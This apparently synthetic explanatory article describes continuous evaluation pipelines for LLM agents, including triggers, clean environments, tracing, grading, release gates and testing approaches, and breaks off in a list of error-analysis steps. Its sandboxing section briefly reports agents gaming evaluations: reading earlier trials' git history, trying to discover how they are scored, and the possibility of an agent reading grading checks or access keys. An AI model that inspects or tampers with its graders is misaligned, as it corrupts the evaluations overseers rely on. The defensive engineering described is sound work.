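# Continuous evaluation pipelines for LLM agents: scenarios, tracing, scoring and release decisions

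## What it means to test an agent continuously

Continuous evaluation means testing an AI agent automatically whenever something about it changes, and using the scores to help decide whether to release the change to users. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) together with the software that runs it. The model works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as a database query or a payment service. Teams that build agents borrowed continuous evaluation from software engineering, where the practice is called continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD). Most of the CI/CD machinery works well for agents, but several of the assumptions behind it do not hold.

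### Continuous integration and delivery

In continuous integration, programmers merge their work into one shared codebase at least once a day, and an automatic build checks every merge. In the routine Fowler (2024) describes in *Continuous Integration*, a programmer changes the code, runs the tests locally and pushes a commit (a recorded change) to the shared main line. A server then fetches the new version, builds the program and runs the tests again, ideally within about ten minutes. If any test fails, the whole build fails and the team fixes it immediately. Continuous delivery automates the remaining steps so that the team can release the latest version whenever it chooses. Continuous deployment automatically releases every version that passes.

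Many companies also test before the merge. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that every test for a project at Google has to pass before an engineer may submit a change, and again before a release. A rule that stops a change when results fall below a set standard is called a gate.

A gate is useful only if its tests reliably catch faults in the product. Fowler imagines an imp who can comment out a line of the product's code or reverse a condition, but cannot change the tests. If the suite is sound, at least one test fails whatever the imp does. Test suites for agents fall far short of that standard.

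AI agents now also work inside CI/CD pipelines, where they patch failed builds and rerun tests. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) examines how much authority to give them, which is a separate subject from testing an agent with CI/CD methods.

### The parts of an agent test

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that can issue refunds, and a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The model receives the message along with standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools, and it outputs a request to call one of them, perhaps an identity check. The surrounding software, called the agent harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the model writes a closing reply. The harness also supplies the system prompt, defines the tools, and controls how much of the conversation goes back to the model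 at each step. A test of an agent always measures the model and harness together, and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes this point in its definitions.

A scenario is one test case, with a starting state (such as a paid order for one kettle, delivered last week), a request or a simulated user (a second language model that plays the customer), and criteria for success. Each attempt the agent makes at a scenario is a trial. The trace is the step-by-step record of a trial's messages, tool calls, tool results and errors. A grader is anything that scores the trial, which can be code, a language model with written criteria (a model judge) or a person.

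In one of Anthropic's worked examples, an agent handles a refund and several graders score the same trial. Code checks that the support ticket is marked resolved and the refund processed. Another check confirms that the trace includes an identity verification, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation message. The trial has a limit of ten turns. A model judge scores more subjective qualities, such as whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

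The *outcome* of a trial is the state of the environment when the trial ends. "Your refund has been issued" is a sentence in the trace, while the outcome is whether the shop's database holds a processed refund for the right order and the right amount. The message and the outcome can easily disagree. The payment service may have timed out and the model may have confirmed the refund anyway. Or the refund may exist but be wrong. One of the six small agent failures that *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) builds into a test set is a refund that uses the order identifier as the amount. The customer could get the same confirmation in all these cases, and a grader that reads only the last message would pass them all.

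### Where the assumptions of software testing fail

A regression happens when a change worsens something that worked before, and regression tests exist to catch this. Ziftci and Cavalcanti (2020), two engineers at Google, describe the assumption behind these tests, which is that each one either always passes or always fails as long as nobody changes the code or the configuration.

Agents routinely break this assumption. Chawla and Koul list three reasons. LLM inference does not repeat exactly even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice. Tools read outside state that may have changed since the last run. Retries and routing decisions change how many times a step runs. So in one trial of the kettle scenario, the agent may fetch the refund policy before asking for the order number. In a second it may reverse that order, and in a third it may misread the delivery date and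 refuse the refund.

Testing is also harder because two of those three trials are acceptable. In conventional software, a tester can often write down the expected output for a given input and compare. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that many replies and many routes to them are acceptable. A check has to allow that variety while still catching real faults. Quality also comes in degrees, which a plain pass or fail doesn't record. According to Anthropic's guide, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately.

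Testing an agent also loses the link between a change and the tests it affects. Build tools for ordinary software keep a graph of dependencies, so an edit to one file triggers only the work that depends on it. No such graph exists for a sentence in a system prompt, which might affect every scenario or none. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one organisation's evolving agent, gives this as the reason for estimating the full score from past results and a partial run, instead of selecting tests by the code that changed as a conventional system would. The alternative is to run every scenario, and each one takes model calls and minutes. In practice, "continuous" can therefore mean less often than every commit. For example, the CI pipeline in *AgentLens* (2026), which tests coding agents, has manual, nightly and weekly modes and flags statistically significant changes against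 a reference version.

### Flaky tests, and why the usual remedies do not transfer

Software engineers already know unstable results from flaky tests, which both pass and fail on the same code. Micco reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google were flaky and that almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. About 84% of the cases where a passing test began to fail involved a flaky test. An average project had around 1,000 tests, so at that rate about 15 would fail on each run for no good reason, and engineers learned to dismiss failures, including real ones.

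To deal with flaky tests, Google reran failures, let engineers mark a test as flaky so that it reported a failure only after three in a row, and quarantined the flakiest tests. Micco acknowledged that a 15-minute test under the three-in-a-row rule takes 45 minutes to report a genuine break, and that quarantine can hide a real bug in the product.

That last drawback matters most for agents. In ordinary software, flakiness often comes from the test or its environment, such as a slow machine or an unreliable third-party library, and little is lost by ignoring it. Another post on Google's testing blog points out that if the randomness is in the production code, ignoring the test means ignoring a production bug. This is the normal case for agents, because customers encounter the same randomness as the test. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong amount in one trial out of five. Under the three-in-a-row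 rule, the test would report a failure only when three trials in a row went wrong, which is 0.8% of the time, even though about one customer in five would get the wrong refund.

Fowler's strictness does not suit agents either. If an agent succeeds 99 times in 100 on each of 100 independent scenarios, a single run of the suite passes every scenario only about 37% of the time. Teams therefore run several trials per scenario and look at success rates, which introduces statistical problems.

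### How an agent changes without a commit

In ordinary software, a change in behaviour usually comes from a commit, and CI relies on this because the commit triggers the tests. For outside components, Fowler advises always referring to a particular version and never to "the latest version".

A team can't fully follow this advice with an agent, because it doesn't control every part that can change. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on choosing which tests to rerun for LLM systems, lists the levels at which a change can occur: the underlying model, the prompts, the inference settings, the ordinary code around the model, and external tools or filters. A team can put its own prompts and settings under version control and pin a model version where the provider allows it, but it can't prevent changes in an external tool, such as a courier's tracking service that starts to return dates in another format.

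Specifications also change. If the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, an agent with the old rule in its prompt will keep applying it, which is now wrong. If the agent looks the policy up, its behaviour changes even though nobody edited the agent. In both cases the scenarios may need new success criteria. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running the regression suite automatically after any change to the model, provider, prompt templates or retrieval ranking, and after major updates to the documents the system draws on.

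The harness needs particular scrutiny because many teams build on one that somebody else maintains. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) held the model fixed and varied only the harness. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, twice each on 50 bug-fixing tasks, for a total of 3,500 runs. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend. Token use, which measures how much text the model processes and is the main driver of cost, rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. One release, which came out a day after its predecessor, fixed the same share of bugs (26%) but used 52% more tokens. Its changes had passed all of the project's automated checks.

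Ben Sghaier and colleagues treat the close match between the two runs as proof that random variation did not cause the swings in the fix rate, which seems too strong. The two runs disagreed on about 12% of tasks. By a rough calculation, that disagreement alone would spread the fix rates of 35 identical releases over about ten percentage points, compared with the 16 observed. The evidence for growth in token use is much stronger. Most coding agents of this type update themselves or prompt the user to update, so a team that builds on one can receive such a release without committing any code.

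Vendors also make changes that unexpectedly degrade their own agents. For six weeks in the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three unrelated changes to the product around the model, whose weights had stayed the same. One change, by Anthropic's account, was an instruction in the system prompt to be less verbose. Combined with other prompt edits, it hurt code quality, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days.

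### From test automation to evaluation-driven development

Kent Beck developed continuous integration in the 1990s as part of Extreme Programming, a method built on short cycles and constant testing. According to *Continuous Integration (CI)*, a page on the Trunk Based Development website, a Chrysler project was using the practice by 1996. JUnit, a testing framework by Beck and Erich Gamma, made automated tests easy to write in Java, and CruiseControl was the first server to run them on every commit.

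Machine-learning systems were hard to test this way well before agents were, because they take their behaviour from data and nobody can fully specify it in advance. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) proposes 28 tests and monitoring needs drawn from systems at Google. One is a release gate much like modern ones. Before a newly trained model handles real traffic, an automated system must "either bless the model or veto it". The paper recommends loose thresholds on a validation set to catch slow decline over many versions, and tighter ones against the previous version to catch a sudden drop. It also recommends breaking scores down by group, because overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy for one country falls by half. Practice lagged behind these recommendations, and no single test was used by more than 80% of the several dozen Google teams surveyed.

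*Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, first posted in November 2024) sets out a four-step process model. The team first writes an evaluation plan based on user goals, legal requirements and the agent's design, and ranks scenarios by how much harm a failure would do. It then develops test cases from existing benchmarks, domain documents, expert knowledge and synthetic data; for a tax assistant, these might cover gig workers or people who owe tax in several states. Third, it evaluates the agent both offline, before release, and online, on the running system. Finally, it analyses the results, adjusts the agent while it runs or redesigns it, and uses what it learns to develop the next round of test cases.

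Xia and colleagues present this as a successor to test-driven development, in which programmers write a pass/fail test before the code that satisfies it. They object that such tests assume fixed requirements and yes-or-no answers, and stop at release. They support this with a literature review in which 125 of 134 academic sources evaluated agents only before deployment, while 11 of 27 tools and other industry sources supported continuous evaluation. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because benchmark papers by nature test agents before deployment, and a tool can offer monitoring without its customers using it.

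Some researchers see more value in the older testing methods. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) applies several of them directly to agents, using recorded traces, canned model responses that make a run repeatable, and ordinary assertions, but its evidence is a set of case studies without measured gains. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found mostly checks of basic functionality and limits on high-risk actions, which together gave only partial protection.

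### Suites for new ability and suites for existing ability

A suite is a set of scenarios that a team runs together for one purpose, so capability tests and regression tests belong in separate suites. A capability suite measures which new tasks the agent can do. Anthropic advises filling it with tasks the agent struggles with, so that the pass rate starts low and has room to rise. A regression suite checks that the agent still handles what it handled before, and its pass rate should be close to 100%. For the refund agent, the broken kettle scenario belongs in the regression suite. A scenario in which a customer paid partly by gift card, returned two of three items and now disputes the amount might start in the capability suite.

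The same score calls for different reactions in capability and regression suites. A 40% pass rate is a reasonable starting point for hard disputes but an emergency for plain refunds. Once a capability suite reaches 100%, it can no longer measure improvement, but its scenarios remain useful, and in Anthropic's scheme they "graduate" into the regression suite.

Regression tests can protect an agent's existing behaviour without requiring the same wording. Breck and colleagues warned against "golden tests", which compare a new model's results with stored ones, because they break often, reveal little about the cause, and tempt engineers to overwrite the stored results without checking them. The framework for regulated software keeps a frozen set of core workflows and past failures, and checks for breached constraints, such as a new factual error, a weakened refusal or leaked personal data. The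 Qwen Code releases suggest that token use should be checked too, since a suite that recorded only bugs fixed would have shown no difference between two versions, even though one used 50% more tokens than the other.

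## The evaluation loop from a change to a release decision

An evaluation pipeline tests a change to an agent and produces evidence for or against releasing it. Suppose the shop's refund agent has this line in its system prompt: "Before you issue a refund, confirm the order number, the items and the amount with the customer." Customers find the conversations too long, so an engineer shortens the line to "Before you issue a refund, confirm the order with the customer." The shop has 40 refund scenarios. The pipeline runs each one five times with the old prompt and five times with the new one, which makes 400 trials. The table shows what happens to the edit at each stage of the loop.

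| Stage | What it takes in | What it produces and stores |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The edit and the list of files it touches | A run number and the versions of everything under test |
| Choice of suite | The list of files and the catalogue of scenarios | A plan: 40 scenarios, five trials each, two prompts |
| Clean environment | The starting state of each scenario | A fresh shop database and test payment service per trial |
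| Parallel trials | The plan and both versions of the agent | 400 conversations and 400 final database states |
| Recording | Messages, tool calls, tool results and errors | 400 traces |
| Grading | Traces and final database states | A verdict from each grader on each trial, with reasons |
| Aggregation | The verdicts | Success rates by scenario and for the whole suite |
| Comparison | The rates for both prompts | Differences by scenario and overall |
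| Gate | The differences and the team's standards | A pass, a block or a request for human review |
| Report | The decision, the differences and the traces | A comment on the proposed edit and an entry in the run history |
| Return of failures | Failures from this run and from live use | New scenarios in a new version of the suite |

### Triggers and the choice of suite

The engineer opens a pull request, which lets colleagues review the edit before it joins the main version. Pipelines commonly run when particular files change. Anthropic's course page *continuous evals in ci* includes a complete worked pipeline for a coding agent. Its evaluation suite runs when a pull request changes the agent's instruction files or the evaluation files. The suite also runs at 2 a.m. every night, so it can detect changes to the model or an outside tool that didn't come through a commit.

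Some pipelines decide how much to run based on which files changed. Microsoft's *waza evals* does this for skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent loads for one kind of task. Editing one skill runs only that skill's scenarios, while editing the shared configuration runs everything. *Evals in CI*, a guide for another Microsoft project, adds a check that needs no model calls. A pull request that changes a prompt, agent or skill fails until it has a matching test.

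Selecting scenarios by file saves money, but it works only if each file affects only its own scenarios. Rewording a skill could easily lead the agent to load it in the wrong conversations, and the skill's own scenarios might never show the problem. The refund edit is in the system prompt and could affect any scenario, so the shop should run all 40.

Not every draft needs the full test suite. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a pipeline with two tiers. Each version first runs through a smoke test of ten cases, which takes less than five minutes. Only versions that pass go on to the full suite of 100 or more cases, which takes up to an hour. The paper reports that this reduces evaluation cost during development by 80%.

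A ten-case smoke test is good at finding gross faults, such as a tool that no longer responds, but much weaker at finding narrow ones. If the shortened line harms only three of the 40 scenarios, ten scenarios drawn at random will miss all three about 41% of the time. Even when the draw includes one, the agent may succeed on that attempt. Passing the smoke test therefore justifies starting the full run, but not releasing the change.

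For some agents, even one full run is slow. The benchmark in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, for an analytics agent at Meta, has 519 questions and takes about three hours. To shorten it, the team sorted the questions by difficulty, estimated from past runs, divided the list into equal bands and took the middle question of each band. With 200 questions chosen this way, the estimated pass rate differed from the full one by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.8 for 200 random questions. A method that chose each question based on the answers so far reduced the difference to 1.0, but the team deployed the fixed sets because they were simpler to operate and let engineers compare results on the same questions across runs.

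Coding agents have the same problem, and the open-source agent OpenHands lets developers run a random 50 or 200 of 500 tasks. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier traces to choose the tasks instead. The method groups tasks by whether the agent solved them before, converts each trace to a list of numbers that represents its content, and picks the tasks closest to the centre of each group. A 10% subset cut token use across six runs from 3.44 billion to 345 million and kept the median error below 5%. The main benefit is protection against an unlucky sample. The worst error was 38% to 46% lower than with the best simpler sampling method, while the average error was only 3% to 11% lower.

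Both studies measure how well a subset estimates the overall score, not whether it catches regressions. A subset can get the overall score almost right and still contain none of the scenarios that a change has broken. The Meta study states that it did not measure missed regressions and recommends running the full benchmark periodically.

### Fixing the versions

Only the prompt should differ between the two halves of the refund test, so the pipeline has to record the version of everything else: the model and its settings, the agent harness, the tools, the scenarios and their starting data, the simulated customer, and the graders, including any judge model and its instructions. A sample report from *AgentLens* lists the model, the judge, the launch arguments, and hashes of the agent's plugin and the task-set configuration. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so any edit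 to the file changes it.

Changes to how answers are graded are easy to overlook when comparing two versions of an agent. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, graded a business-analysis agent that writes long reports. To save money, they first gave the graders only the beginning and end of long answers, which was about 6% of the text for a typical long report. When they supplied the full text of 20 reports, the average quality score for those reports fell from 0.92 to 0.79. A team that switched from excerpts to full text between testing the old prompt and the new one would see a large regression even if the agent's reports were just as good.

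The shop could halve its costs by comparing the new prompt with saved results for the old one. That is safe only if nothing else has changed since the team saved them, which is hard to guarantee when another company hosts the model. If the team runs both prompts side by side instead, an unannounced model update or a slow test server affects both versions alike. After editing a grader, the team can regrade the saved traces of both versions, but after editing a scenario it needs new trials.

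### A clean environment for every trial

Each trial needs its own copy of the shop, with a database containing the paid kettle order, a payment service that moves no real money, and a fixed date so that "delivered last week" stays true whenever the test runs.

If the database isn't reset between trials, one trial can spoil the next. Suppose the agent refunds a kettle in the first trial. In the second, it finds that the shop has already refunded the order. A careful agent refuses to refund it again, and the grader records a failure. An agent that does nothing might pass, because the first trial's refund is still in the database.

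Anthropic has seen state left over from earlier trials both hurt and help an agent. Leftover files, cached data or exhausted memory can make several trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent, so those trials are no longer independent evidence. In some internal tests, Anthropic's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of past code versions) from previous trials.

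The grading code should also be out of the agent's reach. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July had tried to find out how they were being scored. The pipeline in Anthropic's course deletes the evaluation files from the agent's working copy and grades with a copy of them made before any run. It also limits the agent to reading files, editing them and running the project's tests.

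These precautions are sensible but incomplete. The grading copy stays on the same machine, and the agent can edit and run tests, so in principle it could write a test that reads the checks or the access key that the job uses to call the model. Grading on a separate machine after the agent has stopped protects the checks better, but the access key needs separate protection.

Microsoft's guide focuses on credentials. Microsoft prefers short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and gives each job its own directory for login data and caches. Pull requests from forks receive no credentials, so the pipeline checks the format of their tests but doesn't run the agent. AI in Testing Daily's *Trace-Aware Baseline Regression and Credential Isolation for AI Agents* (2026) recommends separate jobs for checking the files, running the agent and posting the results, so that the job running the agent has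 no permission to write to the pull request. For the refund agent, the most important precaution is to keep keys to the real payment service out of the test environment.

### Trials, traces and grades

If an average conversation takes two minutes, 400 trials take more than 13 hours when run one after another and about 20 minutes when run 40 at a time. Each parallel trial needs its own database, because otherwise two agents could refund the same order at the same moment.

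Teams also have to decide where to run the agent under test. In Google's practical lab, *From vibe checks to data-driven Agent Evaluation*, the pipeline deploys each new version to the production platform as a revision that is labeled with the commit's identifier and receives no customer traffic. The pipeline then runs the test cases against this revision in parallel and records each final response and the tool calls. If the scores pass, it moves all traffic to the new revision. Otherwise, customers never encounter it. Testing on the production platform can expose faults that a test on a laptop would miss, such as a missing permission or a timeout between two services.

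The pipeline saves each trial's trace and the final state of the database under the run number, then grades the trials in a separate stage. Because the traces are saved, the shop can add a check next month and apply it to this month's trials without paying to run the conversations again. GitHub's *Measuring what matters* describes a similar pipeline for testing the tools GitHub offers to models, with separate stages for running the benchmarks, evaluating the results and summarising them.

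Some trials end without a usable verdict, for example because the model provider's service fails. The Meta study kept only runs in which at least 80% of the questions produced a valid verdict, and it calculated the pass rate from those. Leaving out invalid trials is reasonable when the cause is outside the agent, but it hides a regression if the new version causes the crashes. The pipeline should therefore count invalid trials for each version and report them separately.

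### Grading again only what changed

Ren and Ahn built a system that applies this separation to live conversations. It evaluates each new conversation turn, recalculates the affected results when the agent's specification or a grader changes, and audits the graders on a schedule. The system first cleans the logs. In Ren and Ahn's case, this removed the 16.1% of turns that came from an internal test account or from clicks on suggested prompts. Simple rules and language models then extract small facts, such as whether the agent delivered an answer, and fixed rules turn the facts into scores. A second model repeats part of the extraction, and the system drops any kind of fact on which the two models agree too rarely. Finally, it compares versions and proposes fixes.

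The system stores each result under a key computed from the grader's version and the exact evidence the grader received. If neither has changed, it reuses the stored result. In a replay of the agent's logs, the system therefore evaluated each of the 8,537 turns from real users only once, which cut the number of turn evaluations by 70%, from 28,044 to 8,537.

This saves work in grading, not in running the agent. It would do little for the shop's prompt edit, because the new prompt produces 200 new conversations that all need grading. It would help if the shop later corrected one of its graders, because the pipeline would rerun only that grader on the saved traces and keep the other graders' verdicts.

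Reusing a verdict on identical evidence is also much safer than reusing one from an earlier version of the agent, because a change to the agent can make it fail questions it used to answer reliably. The Meta study skipped questions whose results had been stable over the previous week and reused their earlier results. With 69% of the questions still running, the average error was 1.5 points, about twice that of a fixed subset of similar size.

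Ren and Ahn's system still works offline in batches. They have not connected it to real releases, and none of the fixes it proposed had gone live when they wrote.

### Aggregation, comparison and the gate

Suppose the old prompt succeeds in 196 of 200 trials and the new one in 188, a fall from 98% to 94%. Across 37 of the scenarios, each prompt succeeds in 181 of 185 trials. The whole difference comes from the other three scenarios, in which the customer returns only part of an order. The old prompt succeeds in all 15 of those trials and the new one in only seven.

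Whether a gate stops this edit depends on what it compares. The Google lab fails a version if any metric averages below 0.75, and both prompts would easily pass. A fixed minimum guards against a bad agent, but an agent can get considerably worse and still pass.

The release gate in *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) compares each candidate with the latest baseline. The paper tests the gate with deliberately worsened prompts for agents that handle customer-service and IT tickets. One version reduced the share of responses that followed policy by 97 and 93 percentage points on the two test sets, and the gate blocked it. A milder version is a more useful test, because almost any gate would catch a drop that large. It lowered policy compliance by eight points on one set and two on the other, and the gate blocked it on both. A gate that blocks a two-point drop may also block harmless changes if scores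 vary by that much between identical runs.

Comparing a release only with the latest version can miss the slow decline that Breck and colleagues warned about. If a gate allows a two-point drop, five releases in a row could each lose one point and pass, lowering the score by five points in total.

An average is also the wrong basis for some decisions. If in one trial the agent refunds more than the customer paid, 199 good trials shouldn't offset it. Ren and Ahn's release rules therefore keep the different kinds of score separate, and they block a release if the agent breaks a rule it must never break or if anything else declines significantly.

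Many results are too unclear for a yes-or-no decision. The gate in *AgentAssay* (2026) can return deploy, block or manual review, which it passes to ordinary CI software as exit codes 0, 1 and 2. It also stops repeating a scenario once the evidence is clear. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) similarly chooses between promote, hold and roll back.

Teams would often use the middle option. Guo and colleagues tried *AgentEval* for four months with 18 engineers, and it raised 23 alerts before release. The teams judged eight of them genuine, 12 borderline and three false. The paper counts all 23 as detected regressions, which is generous. One case is much like the refund edit. A team replaced a structured instruction in a customer-service agent's prompt with free-form text, and the pipeline flagged a significant fall in the quality of the values the agent passed to its account-lookup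 tool. The team restored the old prompt within hours.

The report has to show what went wrong, because an engineer can't tell what to fix from "94%, down from 98%". In a worked example from Anthropic's course, someone shortens a coding agent's instructions and deletes a line that forbids logging the contents of responses. The agent then writes code that logs a customer's name and phone number. The code passes an existing privacy script but fails one other check, and the report prints that check's name and the offending log line. The shop's report would list the three scenarios with links to their traces, in which the agent confirms the order and then refunds it in full. The engineer adds "and the amount to refund" to the shortened line, and the new commit restarts the loop.

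### Scheduled runs at Explyt

AgentLens, from the software company Explyt (July 2026), shows how these stages work together in evaluating a commercial coding agent. Its released task set has 16 scenarios, drawn from interviews with programmers about their recent work and from summaries of real use. A simulated user plays each scenario in two moods, neutral and mildly rude, so one evaluation takes 32 runs. Explyt kept the set small so that it could run evaluations often, but each one can still cost more than $100 with an expensive model.

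A preparation stage first selects the manual, nightly or weekly mode. The pipeline then runs the tasks in parallel, in separate environments for different programming languages and code editors, and stores the raw traces and logs. It merges these into one dataset, calculates the scores, and has judge models write reviews that link to the relevant points in each trace. Next it compares the run with an earlier reference run, called the *anchor*, which the researcher names in manual mode and the pipeline selects in scheduled modes. If the comparison shows a significant decline, the pipeline notifies the maintainers. It saves the run report and the comparison.

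One weekly run exposed a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular way. One conversation crashed while the agent was making several tool calls at once. There was little sign of the crash in the final answers, but it appeared in the trace, in the recorded reason the conversation ended, and explicitly in a judge model's comparison of the two versions.

The scores alone probably would not have revealed the fault. The version that crashed did better than the other on tool and harness stability in seven comparisons and worse in four. The overall difference on that judge's measure was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.089). The case is good evidence for keeping traces and reading the reviews, but it shows little about how reliably the pipeline's statistical alerts find such faults.

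### Returning failures to the suite

After a release, customers will run into situations that the 40 scenarios don't cover. For example, a customer who paid partly by gift card might receive the whole refund in cash. The team then reconstructs the order without the customer's personal details, writes down the correct outcome and adds the case to the suite. In Anthropic's course, the team responsible for an incident writes the new test, and the time this takes is one suggested measure of the pipeline's health.

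The suite now has 41 scenarios. If the team compares the next version's score on all 41 with a saved score from the earlier 40, the agent may appear to have become worse only because the suite has become harder. The team should run the new scenario on the current version as well, both to make the scores comparable and to confirm that the scenario reproduces the fault.

Some incidents can become much cheaper tests that need no model call. Chawla and Koul record every model call, tool call and routing decision in a failed run. In their refund incident, the model requests a refund using the order number as the amount. The regression test passes that recorded request to the current refund tool code and checks that the tool refuses to pay. Such a test can run on every commit, and it gives the same result each time for the same code.

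In Chawla and Koul's benchmark, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code for all six incidents. But they wrote all the incidents, corrections and checks themselves and used simulated models, so the result mainly confirms that the mechanism works. Each recording covers only one input. A test that replays the model's response also cannot detect a fault in an edited prompt, because the recorded response stays the same when the prompt changes. Such a test would protect the shop against a careless change to the refund tool, but the shop would still need live trials to check the shortened prompt line.

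## The main views on how agents should be tested

Two teams could run the same pipeline on the same refund agent and still disagree about whether a trial went well. Suppose that after one trial of the broken kettle scenario, the shop's database holds a $40 refund on the right order. However, the agent asked for the order number twice and told the customer it had checked the delivery date, although the trace contains no such lookup. Practitioners and researchers defend four approaches to testing, which would treat this trial differently.

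### Grade the result

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic argues that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. Many teams start by checking that the agent made specific tool calls in a set order. Anthropic calls this "too rigid" because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's author didn't foresee. For example, a test that required the agent to ask for the refund policy before the order number would fail an agent that asked for the order number first, even if the customer got the same refund.

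Code can often check a result cheaply and consistently. Anthropic recommends using code graders where possible, model judges where code is not enough or the team needs more flexibility, and people sparingly to validate the rest. A database check would pass the kettle trial.

An agent can also fail a test by finding a solution the test's author didn't expect. In a flight-booking test from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. The airline might well disagree, so a scenario has to specify whose interests determine success.

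Anthropic prefers to grade results but still allows checks on steps. Its refund example includes an identity check, which is consistent with its objection to fixed sequences. Skipping that check puts the shop at risk even if the customer turns out to be genuine, while the order of two lookups usually does no harm. Anthropic also concedes that conversational agents typically need model judges, since many requests have several correct answers. It does not trust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts.

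### Write the rules down

For some tasks, the information an agent consults matters as much as the identity check. Flynt (2026) argues in *GroundEval* that for agents working with stored records, "the evidence path is part of the answer". Suppose a customer asks whether the warehouse recorded any damage before dispatch, and the agent says no without opening the warehouse log. The log has no damage entry, so the answer is true. But the next customer's kettle may have one, and the same behaviour would produce a false answer.

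Flynt calls an answer "state-invalid correct" if it matches the facts but the agent reached it without making a required search, or by using a record that it was not allowed to see or that did not exist at the relevant time. A grader that compares only the final answer with the facts would pass such an answer.

Flynt argues that a model judge cannot verify that a record was off limits unless someone supplies the access rules, the dates and the places the agent had to search. Once these are in a form a program can read, the program can compare them with the trace directly, without a judge. Flynt calls this set of machine-checkable conditions a contract. It specifies what the agent must check and which records it may use, but leaves the order of steps open, so Anthropic's objection to fixed sequences does not apply. A contract can still be too strict, for example if it requires the warehouse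 log when the courier's damage report would have been enough.

Flynt also argues that when code does the grading, a change in score between versions must come from the agent's behaviour. That is right, but the behaviour may differ only because it normally varies between trials.

The argument against judges is convincing for dates, permissions and required searches. Flynt doesn't cover style, persuasion, creativity or other subjective qualities. The method also can't check information that the software had already put in the prompt, because no tool call records it. A person has to review each contract, because software drafts it from an observed run and will omit any check that didn't come up in that run. In the kettle trial, the agent would fail a contract that required it to look at the delivery record, but the repeated question would not count against it.

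### Read the whole session

*AgentLens* starts from the user's experience. Developers work with a coding assistant all day, and whether it finished the task is only part of what they notice. An agent can pass a narrow check and still be overconfident or unpleasant to work with, or fail the check after locating the bug correctly and recovering well from an error. Some tasks have no natural pass mark. If a user asks for project documentation, checking that a file exists does little to show whether the text is accurate or readable.

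The team's model judges therefore review the whole session, including the end result, how well the agent followed instructions, avoidable failures, tool use and pleasantness. The team compares such a review to the opinion a developer forms of an assistant after four or five real sessions. In the kettle trial, a good review would mention both the false statement about the delivery date and the repeated question.

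In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument for reading sessions. They are less concerned with pleasantness than with whether a score is credible. A team that releases an agent because of a high score makes three assumptions that a pass rate alone cannot confirm: that the score reflects real ability, that the ability carries over to real use, and that the agent will not do something harmful along the way.

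Kirgis and colleagues respond to the objection that results are what matter in the real world. A test exists to predict later behaviour, they argue, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the tools or the environment. This is their best argument, and it explains why the kettle trial should worry the shop even though the customer got the right amount. They also doubt that better test design would make reading unnecessary, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find.

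Critics also say that model judges recreate the original problem, because the judges themselves need to be evaluated. Kirgis and colleagues answer that finding one specified behaviour in a finished trace is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, but judges may still do this unreliably. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) agree that agents with identical answer accuracy can behave very differently, but warn that judges perform worse on long, complex dialogues, especially when the judges are small models.

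Adding a check is sometimes less work than reading logs. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues list include agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A single pass/fail score would not distinguish this from a refund that never went through, but a second check on the amount in the database would.

*AgentLens* still includes formal checks, such as running the project's tests, as one of six equally weighted parts of its overall score, and the team bases its confidence in its judges on small, informal comparisons with human graders. Kirgis and colleagues concede that log analysis is not sufficient, and they want people to validate a judge's labels on logs that were not used to tune that judge. Both groups also have commercial or institutional interests in the subject. Most of the AgentLens team works at Explyt, whose assistant the benchmark tests, and several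 of Kirgis's co-authors work at organisations that make log-reading tools.

### Start from real traces

Outcome checks, contracts and review criteria all require a team to decide what a good run looks like. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, doubt that a team can do this well before it has read what its agent actually does. They put human error analysis first, and hamel.dev's *AI Evals* sets out how to do it:

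1. The team collects about 100 varied traces, from real users if it has any.
2. Someone who understands the users reads at least 30 of them without help from a model and writes free-form notes on what went wrong. Beginners note only the first failure in each trace, because later ones often follow from it.
3. The reader groups the notes into kinds of failure and counts each kind.
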